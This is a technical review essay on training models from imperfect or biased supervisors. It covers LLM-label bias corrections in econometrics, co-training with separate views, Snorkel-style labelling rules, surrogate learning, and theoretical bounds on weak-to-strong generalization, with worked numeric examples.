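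Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a reading program in American elementary schools, human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, and the model that agreed best with the human graders did not give the closest estimate. The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The human labels in this study came from crowdworkers and may also contain errors, but because the models' results contradict each other, at least some of them must be wrong.

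The usual remedy is to check some of the labels by hand. Ludwig and colleagues recommend running one regression on the model's labels and another, on a small random sample, with the model's errors as the outcome. The second regression estimates the bias, which the researcher subtracts from the first regression's estimate. They tried this on samples of 5,000 bills with 250 trusted labels each. Estimates that were often badly biased became almost unbiased after the correction, and 125 trusted labels worked about as well.

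*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that uncorrected regressions on model labels falsely found effects 30% to 38% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. One correction method lowered the rate to 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

It is less clear how much the model's labels add once a researcher has trusted labels. Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected estimates always had a lower average squared error than estimates from the trusted labels alone. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, however, 1,000 human labels used alone gave the best trade-off between false discoveries and missed or reversed effects. The two studies used different measures and different numbers of human labels, so both may be right. The gain also depends on the task. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of moral dilemmas that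 added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues expect such corrections to work better for labelling text, where people disagree less about the right answer.

Other work tries to get more out of imperfect labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a model's full set of probabilities, instead of only its top answer, can affect how precise the corrected estimates are. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces trusted labels with three or more imperfect labellers. Any method of that kind must assume something about how the labellers' errors are related. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that different language models' errors are independent, because the models learned from much of the same text.

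### From coefficients to individual predictions

The errors that matter to a developer differ from those that matter to an economist, because a developer wants the student to be right about each case, while an economist usually wants to estimate one coefficient, such as the effect of a drug or a reading program.

Shrinkage matters less, because a student whose scores all shrink by half still ranks the claims correctly. In contrast, an economist who reports half the true effect of a drug has made a serious mistake.

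Errors that cancel out in a linear regression matter more for a language model. Suppose short, medium and long claims are equally common, and the checker's pass rate is 10 points too high for short claims, 20 points too low for medium ones and 10 points too high for long ones. The covariance between length and error is zero, so a straight line through the labels has the correct slope. A language model can fit more than straight lines, so it can learn all three errors. For such a student, zero correlation between error and input does not guarantee class-conditional noise. A developer also cannot list the relevant features in advance, as an economist with a handful of variables can, because a text has too many features.

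Correcting a student's predictions afterwards is also harder than correcting an economist's coefficients. The economist subtracts one number from each coefficient and can often estimate that number from a few hundred trusted labels. To correct individual predictions, a developer would need to know the supervisor's average error for every kind of input. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that learns this error as a function of the input, which works if the learned function is accurate. But if an audit sample is enough to learn that function, it might also be enough to learn the task without the supervisor.

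If the wording is enough to judge the claims, the developer can remove the outlet from the input, because the developer doesn't need to estimate the outlet's effect. Economists usually don't have this option. Someone who wants to know the effect of a drug, for example, has to keep the drug in the regression.

### Questions to ask about a supervisor

Before choosing what the student sees, a developer should have at least provisional answers to these questions:

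- What does the label record? If it records a cost, an approval or a complaint, who is likely to have a high or low value for reasons unrelated to the truth?
- What did the supervisor look at, and which parts of it led to mistakes? For the fact-checker, the phone call is mostly useful and the outlet's reputation mostly misleading.
- Among examples with the same correct label, which kinds does the supervisor get wrong most often? The fact-checker's overall accuracy is 75%, which gives no hint that it passes half of all false claims from reputable outlets. Answering this takes an audit sample, and the developer should look at misses and false alarms separately.
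- Do the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than 1 for every kind of example? Where they don't, the labels are useless or worse.
- Does whatever caused the mistakes also affect the student's input? Leaving race out of the hospital software did not help, because unequal access to care had affected the insurance records as well.
- Would a different label be better than a restricted input? If the supervisor errs because a claim is hard to understand, the developer cannot hide the difficulty without hiding the claim.

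## Finding two separate views in text

A developer who knows which evidence misleads the supervisor must still find other evidence in the text for the student to use. Researchers have looked for such pairs of views in text since the 1990s, mostly to reduce the number of labels they need. In co-training, they train two models on different views of the same examples, and each model labels examples for the other. Most of these experiments start from a few correct labels or nearly certain rules, and none of those described here starts from a supervisor with a known bias. They are therefore better evidence of whether a text has two usable views than of whether hiding one removes errors.

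### Web pages and the links that point to them

Blum and Mitchell tested their idea on 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to recognise course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. One classifier used only the words on a page, while the other used only the words in links to that page from other pages in the collection.

They set aside a quarter of the pages for testing and gave the classifiers 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages. Then came 30 rounds of co-training. In each round, each classifier went through a pool of 75 unlabelled pages and picked the one it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. These pages joined the training set with the labels the classifiers had given them. The error rates are averages over five runs:

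| Classifier | 12 labelled pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in the links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the page classifier's errors but barely helped the link classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express the right rule. If so, a developer dividing two views between supervisor and student should usually give the student the richer one.

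The trial does not isolate the effect of keeping the views apart. Both classifiers trained on the whole growing set, so the page classifier learned from its own confident guesses as well as the link classifier's. It is also doubtful that the views are independent, even if different people write the pages and the links, because these links came from the same four departments. Some lecturers probably linked to their own courses, and anyone who links to a course page is likely to copy its title.

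Blum and Mitchell also fit an earlier method by Yarowsky (1995) into their scheme. The method determines which meaning of a word is intended, such as whether "plant" means a factory or a living thing. One view is the document the word appears in, since a word nearly always keeps the same meaning throughout a document. The other view is the words nearby. A label for one occurrence therefore carries over to every other occurrence in the same document, and the words around those occurrences provide new clues for labeling other documents.

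### The spelling of a name and its context

In *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification* (1999), Collins and Singer used two views from the same sentence to sort names into people, organisations and locations. In a phrase like "Maury Cooper, a vice president", one view is the spelling, "Maury Cooper", and the other is the context, "president". They extracted about 89,000 such pairs from the *New York Times*. The two views are plausibly independent because writers choose a description to suit what the name refers to, however it is spelled.

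The only supervision was seven spelling rules. New York, California and U.S. were locations, Microsoft and I.B.M. were organisations, any name containing "Mr." was a person, and any name containing "Incorporated" was an organisation. The program used these rules to label the names they covered and learned which contexts went with each label. It then used the contexts to label more names, learned new spelling rules from those, and repeated the cycle. It added only a few frequent rules at a time, and only if they matched the current labels more than 95% of the time.

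Collins and Singer's algorithm correctly classified 91.3% of 877 names labelled by hand, compared with 45.8% for calling every name an organisation. Separating the views contributed almost nothing to this accuracy. Yarowsky's algorithm, which mixes spelling and context, reached 81.3%. When Collins and Singer made it add rules as cautiously as their own algorithm, still without separating the views, it reached 91.2%, a difference of one name from their result.

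Their data also suggest how a student could still learn the supervisor's errors under such a split. One sentence mentions a partner at the law firm Steptoe & Johnson. A supervisor that judges names by spelling and labels any pair of surnames as people will make most of its mistakes on firms named after their founders, and those names often follow the words "partner at". A student that sees only the context will then learn that "partner at" introduces people. Spelling and context are related here even among organisations, because the kind of organisation affects both.

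### When the text has no natural split

Most texts have no second part written by someone else. Nigam and Ghani's *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000) found that when the features have a natural, independent split, methods that use it outperform methods that don't. Without a natural split, co-training on an artificial one could still outperform methods that used no split.

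The simplest artificial split divides the vocabulary at random, so each model sees about half the words in every text. This can work because text is repetitive. An article about football contains so many football words that either half reveals the subject.

The same repetition makes a random split a poor way to hide the supervisor's evidence. If the fact-checker in the running example is too lenient about football, the student can still recognise a claim about football from half of the words and predict the leniency. A random split can reduce the number of labels needed, but it leaves most errors that depend on subject or style as predictable as before.

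*The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training* considers the extreme case in which one view is a copy of the other. The two views are then equally good for the task, but a model that labels examples for its own duplicate is only training on its own output, mistakes included. The essay also argues that independent views are useful even when neither is enough to determine the label, as in the fact-checker's case.

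In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (2003), Ng and Cardie chose a task with no natural split into two views. The task was coreference resolution, which means working out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing, such as "the senator" and "she". Their system described each pair of phrases by 25 features, including whether the two agree in gender and how many sentences lie between them. They divided the features in three ways: at random, by linguistic type, and by a search that built up two accurate views one feature at a time. For each of two standard collections, MUC-6 and MUC-7, they used one labelled text and 29 unlabelled ones.

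They compared co-training with two methods that keep all the features together. In self-training, several models trained on resampled versions of the labelled text vote on the unlabelled pairs, and a pair joins the training data only if the vote is unanimous. Expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model to those estimates. Ng and Cardie added a step that selects useful features. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of the system's links that are right (precision) with the share of true links that it finds (recall):

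| Method | MUC-6 | MUC-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled text only | 55.5 | 43.8 |
| Co-training, best split and settings | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Self-training | 64.1 | 58.3 |
| Expectation-maximisation with feature selection | 65.4 | 60.5 |

Even these co-training scores are inflated, because they come from the settings that did best on the test data. On MUC-6 the score peaked after 220 rounds and fell below its starting point by about round 570. With so few labels, a developer has no principled way to choose when to stop. The self-training scores also come from the best setting, but self-training performed about equally well with any committee of seven or more models.

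On MUC-6, co-training raised precision from 52.9% to 81.9% but lowered recall from 58.3% to 47.5%. Ng and Cardie conclude that neither half of the features was enough to learn the task, because the split stops a model from combining clues from both halves.

Pierce and Cardie ran into difficulties in 2001 when they applied co-training to large language datasets to mark the boundaries of simple noun phrases. According to *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006), the quality of the labels that the two models exchanged was crucial, so Pierce and Cardie had a person correct the labels. Muslea and colleagues ask for less of the person's time by sending only the examples on which the two views lead to different predictions, since at least one of the predictions must be wrong. The person therefore never sees a mistake that both views share.

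Ng and Cardie's success with self-training would probably not carry over to a biased supervisor, because they started from correct labels and their models had little systematic error to repeat. A student that could see the outlet's name and trained itself in the same way from the fact-checker's labels would start out overrating reputable outlets, then reinforce that error by training on its own labels.

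### Labels from material the student never receives

A developer can also have the labeller work from a different document. Hospitals, for instance, keep a written report with almost every scan. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system that combines many rough labelling rules. In one application, radiologists helped write rules that labelled 3,851 lung X-ray reports. An image classifier then learned from the X-rays and these labels without seeing the reports.

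In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on chest X-rays, knee X-rays, head scans and recordings of brain activity. For each task, a clinician took less than a day to write the rules, which averaged 14 per task and about six lines of code each. One rule marks a report as abnormal if it contains a word starting with "pneumo". The software estimated each rule's accuracy from how the rules agreed and disagreed with one another, then merged their outputs into one probability per example.

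The models trained on these labels had an AUC 8.50 points higher, on average, than models trained on hand labels that would take physicians months to produce. They came within an average of 3.75 points of models trained on ten times as many hand labels, which would take years of physician time. Performance also kept improving as Dunnmon and colleagues added unlabelled scans without changing the rules, which the theory of independent errors predicts.

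The design hides the causes of some errors better than others. The "pneumo" rule mislabels a report that says "no pneumothorax". The X-ray doesn't show how the radiologist phrased a normal finding, so the image model can hardly predict this mistake. But the radiologist wrote the report from the same X-ray, so the causes of other errors can be visible to the model. If the radiologist overlooks a faint fracture, the rules will label the image as normal, and the model could learn to miss faint fractures too. Another kind of rule treats short reports as a sign of a normal scan. A pacemaker might make a healthy patient's report longer, and it is easy to spot on a chest X-ray, so the model could also learn this rule's error.

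The comparison with hand labels does not settle how much the radiologists' own mistakes matter, because the hand labels share those mistakes with the rules. The chest X-ray labels came from the radiologist who had originally read the image, and the head scan labels came from one annotator who read the reports. The comparison therefore mostly measures what is lost by replacing a careful reader with a few lines of code. The test labels are more informative, because two doctors agreed on each one for both tasks. On these labels, the models trained on rules did not differ significantly from those trained on the large hand-labelled sets.

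*Snorkel* includes another example, in which crowdworkers' votes supply the labels for a model that reads tweets. The paper counts this as the same sort of design because votes and tweets are different kinds of data. But the workers presumably read the tweets before voting, so anything in the tweets that misled them is also in the student's input. A developer has to trace a label back to what the labeller looked at.

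Google's reason for separating the evidence was practical. Some internal data is too slow, expensive or private to use in a running product, but engineers can still use it to label training examples. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) reports on three such projects. In one, 140 labelling sources used aggregate statistics, graphs of relationships and existing models to identify events of interest, while the student saw only features available at the moment of the event. None of the sources could run directly on the student's inputs. The student found 58% more events than one trained on a cruder combination of the same sources. Both students had the same restricted view, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the restriction.

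The other two projects classified content by topic and by product, and the separation was only partial. Some rules used the web address of a link or Google's database of known entities, but others searched the content itself for keywords. The table gives F-measures on a scale where 100 is the score of a model trained on 11,000 to 14,000 hand-labelled examples:

| | Topics | Products |
|---|---|---|
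| All the rules, used directly | 93.9 | 102.7 |
| Student trained on all the rules | 117.5 | 105.2 |
| Student trained on pattern rules only | 86.1 | 62.5 |

The student outperformed its supervisor on both tasks. Without the rules that relied on slow or internal resources, it did much worse, and the loss was all in precision. On topics, precision fell by half while recall rose. This would happen if the student had access to the patterns behind the remaining rules and reproduced their false alarms. But the remaining rules may also simply have produced less accurate labels, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

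### Using one feature as the label

Independence allows a developer to do without a labeller. *Surrogate Learning* (2008) takes one feature out of each example and trains a model to predict it from the others. Call the withheld feature W, with values 0 and 1. If W is independent of the other features given the truth, the linear formula for a supervisor's labels applies with W in place of the label. Solving it for t, the chance that the truth is positive given X, gives:

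t = (P(W = 1 | X) − b)/(1 − a − b)

Here a is the chance that W is 0 for a true positive, and b is the chance that W is 1 for a true negative.

The model can learn P(W = 1 | X) from unlabelled examples, because every example includes a value of W. The developer needs correct labels only to estimate a and b by counting, and these labelled examples do not need to include X.

The paper's first application was matching about 20,000 physicians' records to a database of about a million. W recorded whether two records gave the same year of graduation, and X recorded how similar they were in name, address, phone number and specialty. Two records of the same physician almost always give the same year, so a is close to zero. Two different physicians may have graduated in the same year by coincidence, but that is unrelated to whether their addresses are alike. The model achieved 96% precision and 95%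 recall without using any hand-matched records. A conventional model trained on half of the roughly 500 hand-matched records achieved 96% and 94%.

Suppose a is zero and two different physicians share a year of graduation 2% of the time. If a pair's names and addresses imply a 51% chance of the same year, then t = (0.51 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.5. If the developer then finds that the years match, the chance that the records belong to one physician rises to 0.5/0.51, or 98%. The developer can therefore withhold a feature during training and still use it in the final decision. The method would have trouble with a married couple who studied together, as they may share a surname, an address and a year of graduation.

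The second application used only text, to find sentences in financial news about one company taking over another. The program searched about 700,000 articles for five phrases, such as "offer for", and paired the companies that appeared together in the matching sentences. It then collected other sentences from around the same time. About 12,000 mentioned both companies in a pair, and about 120,000 mentioned one of them and some other company. A model learned to tell the two groups apart by their wording.

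The supervisor groups sentences by which companies they mention, while the student uses only their phrasing. The phrasing of sentences that are not about a takeover should not depend on their group, so takeover language should be the only consistent difference between the groups. In a hand-checked sample, 66% of the sentences that mentioned both companies were about a takeover. Among those the student scored above its threshold, 83% were about a takeover, and these included 94% of the takeover sentences.

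The assumption is less well supported here than for the physicians, and *Surrogate Learning* presents it as speculation. Companies in takeover talks also appear together in sentences about creditors and court hearings, and a model could mistake that vocabulary for takeover language. In one of the paper's examples, US Airways asks Delta's creditors to support postponing a hearing. The model correctly gave this sentence a low score, but one example is weak evidence that it generally avoids the mistake.

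### Options for a modern task

Using a language model as the supervisor makes labels cheap but does not separate the evidence. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) labels unlabelled text by prompting a large language model. The model has to read a text to label it, so anything in the text can cause its errors, and a student that reads the same text can learn them. The developer has to decide what else the supervisor could read. The table compares four possibilities:

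| Split | Supervisor's evidence | Student's view | Where it is likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and content | Who made a claim, and what a phone call confirms | The wording of the claim | House style and subject matter |
| Metadata and text | Dates, links, names of the parties | The text without them | Mentions of the same facts in the text |
| Two languages | The French version | The English version | Everything that survives translation |
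| Tool output and prose | Test results, calculations, database searches | A written explanation | Mentions of cases the tool handles badly |

Translation is the weakest of these. A faithful translation is nearly a copy, so it mostly hides errors that depend on the wording, such as those caused by a misleading keyword or a pun. If the supervisor misunderstands a claim because it is technical, the student can still learn that error, because the claim is just as technical in the other language.

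Metadata is often easy to collect because computers record it automatically, and the physicians' records show that a well-chosen item can replace hand labels. But whatever makes the metadata informative about the truth must not also shape the text. An outlet's name doesn't meet this condition, because the outlet's house style affects how its articles are written.

Tools are a promising source of labels because many of their errors are unrelated to the text the student reads. Suppose a student must predict whether a software change works from the programmer's description of it, and automated tests supply the labels. If a working change fails a test because a server was slow, the label is wrong, but the description doesn't show that. But if the tests never cover leap years, calendar changes that mishandle them will pass, and the descriptions will probably mention the calendar, so the student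 could learn this error. A student that reads the code itself has even more clues to what the tests miss.

None of these splits comes with a guarantee, and checking one for independence takes a good number of correct labels.

### When the supervisor has to read the same text

Sometimes the question is about the text itself. To grade an essay on the quality of its argument, both the teacher and the student model have to read it. If a confident tone impresses the teacher, the student can detect that tone too. Splitting the essay between them does not help, because a teacher who reads only the first half cannot judge whether the conclusion follows, and the author's tone is likely to be the same in both halves.

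Tasks of this kind include coreference, judging whether a summary is clear or a reply is polite, and predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues' student models did poorly on the last of these.

Some of these tasks have parts that a supervisor can check against outside evidence. The supervisor can look up the dates and quotations in an essay without seeing how the essay uses them, and a developer could train a student on those labels. Judging whether the argument holds together would need another method. For a mathematical proof, a program can check the argument itself from a different text, once someone has translated the proof from ordinary language into a formal one. The errors then come mainly from the translation, although a vague step in the original makes a bad translation more likely.

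Outside evidence about the essay as a whole, such as its author's mark in an oral exam, may measure something other than how well the essay is argued. The examiner never saw the essay, so its tone could not have influenced the mark. But the mark reflects how much the author knows and how well the author speaks, and a knowledgeable author can write a badly argued essay. A student model trained on such marks would learn to recognise knowledgeable authors, much as the hospital software learned to recognise expensive patients.

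## When the two views are only roughly independent

Some examples are hard with either kind of evidence. A claim about bond markets may confuse the source the fact-checker phones, and its wording may give the student no clue to whether it is true. The fact-checker and the student then make errors on the same claims more often than they would if their errors were independent, even among claims with the same correct label.

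Suppose half of all claims are simple and half are technical. The checker and the student are each right on 95% of the simple claims and 60% of the technical ones, and within each half their errors are independent. Each is wrong on 22.5% of all claims, so if their errors were also independent overall, both would be wrong on 5.1% of claims. Instead, both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 8.1%.

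Once we know both the correct label and the difficulty, the errors are independent again. *Integrated Weak Learning* (2022) suggests a model of this kind for supervisors whose labels depend on one another, but leaves it for future work. In that model, a hidden variable affects all the labels.

The harm from shared difficulty depends on the direction of the checker's errors. If the checker errs equally in both directions on technical claims, the student's scores for them move toward 0.5. This does little damage, because the wording of these claims leaves their truth in doubt anyway. But sources who don't understand a question may tend to say yes. If the checker therefore passes 90% of true technical claims and 70% of false ones, a technical claim with a 40% chance of being true scores 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.78, which is higher than the 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725 for a simple claim with a 75% chance.

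### Agreement between the views

Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes full independence and gives no way to calculate a student's error from unlabelled examples. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester supplied one in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001). They consider two rules, one for each view, which may answer "no opinion" on some examples. If the views are independent given the true label, only that label can make the rules agree more often than chance, so rules that agree a great deal must both be tracking it.

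Let d be the share of examples that the second rule gives a certain label and the first rule labels differently, leaving out those on which the first has no opinion. With plenty of data and d below one half, the first rule's error rate on examples that truly have this label is at most

d/(1 − 2d)

If a rule based on wording rejects 10% of the claims that a rule based on phone calls passes, it wrongly rejects at most 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of true claims. The two rules would agree just as often if both swapped the labels "true" and "false", so agreement alone does not show which label is which, but a few correct labels are enough to tell.

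The bound is of little use with a poor supervisor. In the running example, the student that is right 90% of the time rejects about 32% of the claims the checker passes. The formula then gives an upper bound of 87.5% on the share of true claims the student rejects, but the actual share is 10%.

The bound also depends on independence. Suppose a tenth of claims are misleading in both views, and each rule gets 90% of those claims wrong and 2% of the rest. The two rules disagree on about 5.3% of claims, which gives a bound of 6%, but each rule's true error rate is 10.8%. Dasgupta and colleagues knew that the assumption is at best approximately true in practice, and proposed that later work allow a small amount of dependence.

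Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that independence is a very restrictive assumption that real data typically violate. The assumption covers every feature of both views, so if true claims about football tend to come from sources who answer the phone at once, the views are dependent, even when neither rule uses the topic or how quickly the source answers. Abney's weaker condition concerns only the two rules and allows some dependence between them, and the earlier results on agreement still hold under it. An algorithm that chose rules to increase agreement did about as well as Collins and Singer's at classifying names.

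It is hard to say what this condition requires of a particular dataset. Muslea and colleagues complain that Abney defines weak dependence without an intuitive account of its practical consequences. (Abney's 2002 paper proposed a different condition for Yarowsky's algorithm, which does not separate the views. Two years later Abney called that one "ultimately unsatisfactory".)

Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training Under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, still assume full independence when they prove that co-training reduces error from round to round.

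### Expansion

A much weaker condition is enough if the labels are reliable. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, consider two models that recognise positive examples, each from its own view. Each model is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. The positive examples are expanding if, whatever the two models currently recognise,

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min(P(both are confident), P(neither is confident))

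for some ε above zero. Examples on which exactly one model is confident are the useful ones, because that model can label them for the other. Expansion means that such examples never run out before the job is done.

Take a small graph of true claims. They come in four kinds of wording, W1 to W4, and the phone calls produce four kinds of answer, P1 to P4. Only eight combinations occur, all equally often:

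- W1 occurs with P1 and P2.
- W2 occurs with P2 and P3.
- W3 occurs with P3 and P4.
- W4 occurs with P4 and P1.

At the start, the wording model recognises only W1. In each round, both models learn from every combination that at least one of them already recognises:

| Round | Wordings recognised | Answers recognised | Both confident | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | W1 | none | 0 | 2 | 6 |
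| 1 | W1 | P1, P2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | W1, W2, W4 | P1, P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | W1, W2, W4 | all | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | all | all | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case in this graph is a pair of models that recognise W1, W2, P2 and P3. Both models are then confident on three combinations, exactly one is confident on two, and neither is confident on three, so ε is 2/3.

If the graph instead links W1 and W2 only to P1 and P2, and W3 and W4 only to P3 and P4, it still has eight combinations and two answers for every wording. But once the models recognise the first four combinations, no combination has exactly one confident model, so expansion is zero and learning stops halfway. This could happen if the first group were claims about sport and the second claims about finance, with no wording or answer in common.

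Under full independence, all sixteen combinations would occur, and a model that could label W1 could give the other model labels for all four answers in one round. Abney's weak dependence, as Balcan and colleagues state it, also requires every answer to occur with W1 at least a fixed fraction as often as it does overall. P3 and P4 never occur with W1, so the original graph does not meet this condition, but it still expands. Even nearly identical views can expand. In one of the paper's examples, the two views are identical except for one randomly chosen coordinate out of d, and ε is of order 1/d. The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε, so training on such views takes longer.

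Expansion can replace independence only if each view is sufficient to determine the label and the models are never "confident but wrong". The fact-checker violates the second condition because it passes 30% of false claims.

Balcan and colleagues give a rough analysis of what happens when a small share of examples links positives to negatives. At first, coverage of the positives grows exponentially while precision declines slowly. When few positives remain, precision drops quickly unless the developer stops the process. Simulations with noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% broadly agreed with this analysis. Ng and Cardie's scores on coreference, which peaked and then fell below their starting point, would also fit it.

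Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, prove that two models can improve each other if they disagree enough at the start, and that the disagreement and the errors level off after a number of rounds. This does not conflict with the earlier bound, because models that already agree on everything have nothing to learn from each other, whether they are right or wrong.

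### Is a fixed label ever noise?

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to treating a weaker model's mistakes as noise. They write that when a rule or a small model supplies the labels, there is "no exogenous noise process that corrupts the training labels". Such a labeler gives the same text the same label every time, so the chance of an error on any given input is either 0 or 1, which rules out class-conditional noise.

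The objection applies when the supervisor and student read the same text, as in the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, but not when they see separate evidence. The supervisor's evidence can completely determine a label that is still random given what the student sees. For example, two similarly worded claims can get different labels because one source was frank and the other was not. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) relies on the same point in its analysis of co-training.

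Lang and colleagues' own mathematics supports this reply. They define a neighbourhood for each example, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a text, and consider students that usually give neighbours the same answer. Suppose the supervisor mislabels two of ten paraphrases of a true claim. A student that must answer all ten alike can match the two wrong labels only by contradicting the eight correct ones, so it fits the labels best by getting the claim right.

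Their version of expansion measures how widely this happens. Among examples with the same correct label, take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled ones that the student could get right. The share of mislabelled examples with a neighbour in this set must be more than c times the set's share of the correctly labelled examples. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on these examples. For a student that always answers neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well, a simple form of the bound is

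true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the examples and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, the bound is 40% when c is 0 and 10% when c is 1.

To recover Blum and Mitchell's case, Lang and colleagues count two examples as neighbours if they look identical in the student's view. Any student then answers neighbours alike, because it cannot tell them apart. Independence spreads the mislabelled examples evenly over the student's view, which makes c equal to 1, and a tighter version of the bound becomes

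true error ≤ (disagreement with the labels − α)/(1 − 2α)

The fact-checker is wrong on 20% of true claims, and the 90%-accurate student disagrees with its labels on 26% of them. The formula gives (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6 = 10%, the student's error rate. The bound from agreement alone was 87.5%. The improvement comes from knowing α, which the developer needs an audit sample to measure.

In this setting, no student can give neighbours different answers, however capable it is. When the student and supervisor read the same text, though, the developer can only hope that the student treats paraphrases alike.

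### A test on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues checked their condition on 50,000 movie reviews, half for training and half for testing. The supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. It labelled only 6% of reviews. One student was a linear classifier on word counts. The other was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The table gives accuracy on the test reviews, in per cent:

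| Test reviews | Rule | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, not labelled | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, not labelled | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on correct labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The word-count student reproduced the rule exactly and labeled all the remaining reviews negative. The SentenceBERT student could not fit the rule exactly and did much better.

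To measure expansion, the researchers had language models paraphrase reviews, including versions that swapped one of the two words for the other. They estimated c at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. For negative reviews, the resulting error bound was 5%, below the rule's 11%, and the student's error in the worst of five training runs was 4%. For positive reviews the bound was 37%, above the rule's 33%, and the worst run had an error of 35%. The theory thus separated the class where the student reliably improved on its supervisor from the one where it did not. (The average gain of two points on positive reviews is smaller than the variation between runs.)

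These figures indicate that the condition can hold, but they do not guarantee it. The calculation covered only one task and one very crude rule, and it left out the term for students that answer paraphrases inconsistently. The search for the worst-expanding set was also heuristic.

The contrast between the two students matters more to a developer. Both had the same text and labels, and the only protection against copying was that SentenceBERT's features do not make two particular words easy to detect. A large model fine-tuned on the same labels could probably learn to detect them. Deleting both words from the input would prevent any student from detecting them directly.

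### What a linear student inherits

Li and Cai make no assumption that the supervisors' errors are independent. For a linear student that fits the labels as closely as its features allow, they give an exact formula for the squared error:

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

Here A is the error that would remain even with correct labels. The student improves on its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than A.

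Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data cannot settle this uses two worlds that look identical. Suppose two supervisors score articles, and each article has three features, u, z and v. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The supervisors give these scores:

- Supervisor 1 gives 2u + z + v.
- Supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v.

The student can use u and z but not v. It might lack the capacity to represent v, or the developer might have withheld it; the mathematics is the same. A student of supervisor 1 learns 2u + z, and a student of supervisor 2 learns −2u + z. In the first world the true score is u/2 + v, and in the second it is −u/2 − v. Squared errors are then:

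| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

In the first world, supervisor 1 uses v correctly. Its error is 1.5u + z. The student learns all of this error, and losing v adds 1 to its squared error. In the second world, supervisor 1's error is 2.5u + z + 2v. Withholding v removes 4 from the squared error and adds 1, so the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's. The articles, the scores and the trained students are the same in both worlds, even though withholding v increases the student's error in the first and reduces it in the second.

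The best mixture of the two supervisors also differs between the two worlds. The student's error is 2 with the best weights for its own world and 3 with the best weights for the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without correct labels can guarantee a lower error.

A small audit sample can distinguish the two worlds. To choose the weights, the developer needs the average product of the true score and u, which is 0.5 in the first world and −0.5 in the second. To judge whether withholding v helps, the developer needs the average product of the true score and v, which is 1 or −1. Choosing weights for m supervisors requires at most m − 1 such averages, however many features the student has. The extra error from estimating them is inversely proportional to the number of correct labels.

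### Fine-tuning a whole network

Li and Cai's formulas assume that the student's answers are linear in its labels, so that training on the average of two supervisors' labels gives the average of their two students. Fitting a final layer on frozen features meets this condition if the training settings do not depend on the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning does not meet it, because it also changes the features, and neither does choosing new settings for each supervisor. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open whether accuracy and value to the student diverge as often in practice.

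The two-worlds argument still holds when the student is a fine-tuned pretrained model. Any training procedure that receives the same articles and labels in both worlds is as likely to produce a given student in one world as in the other. Pretraining may make the right student more likely, but the developer cannot use the labels to check whether it has.

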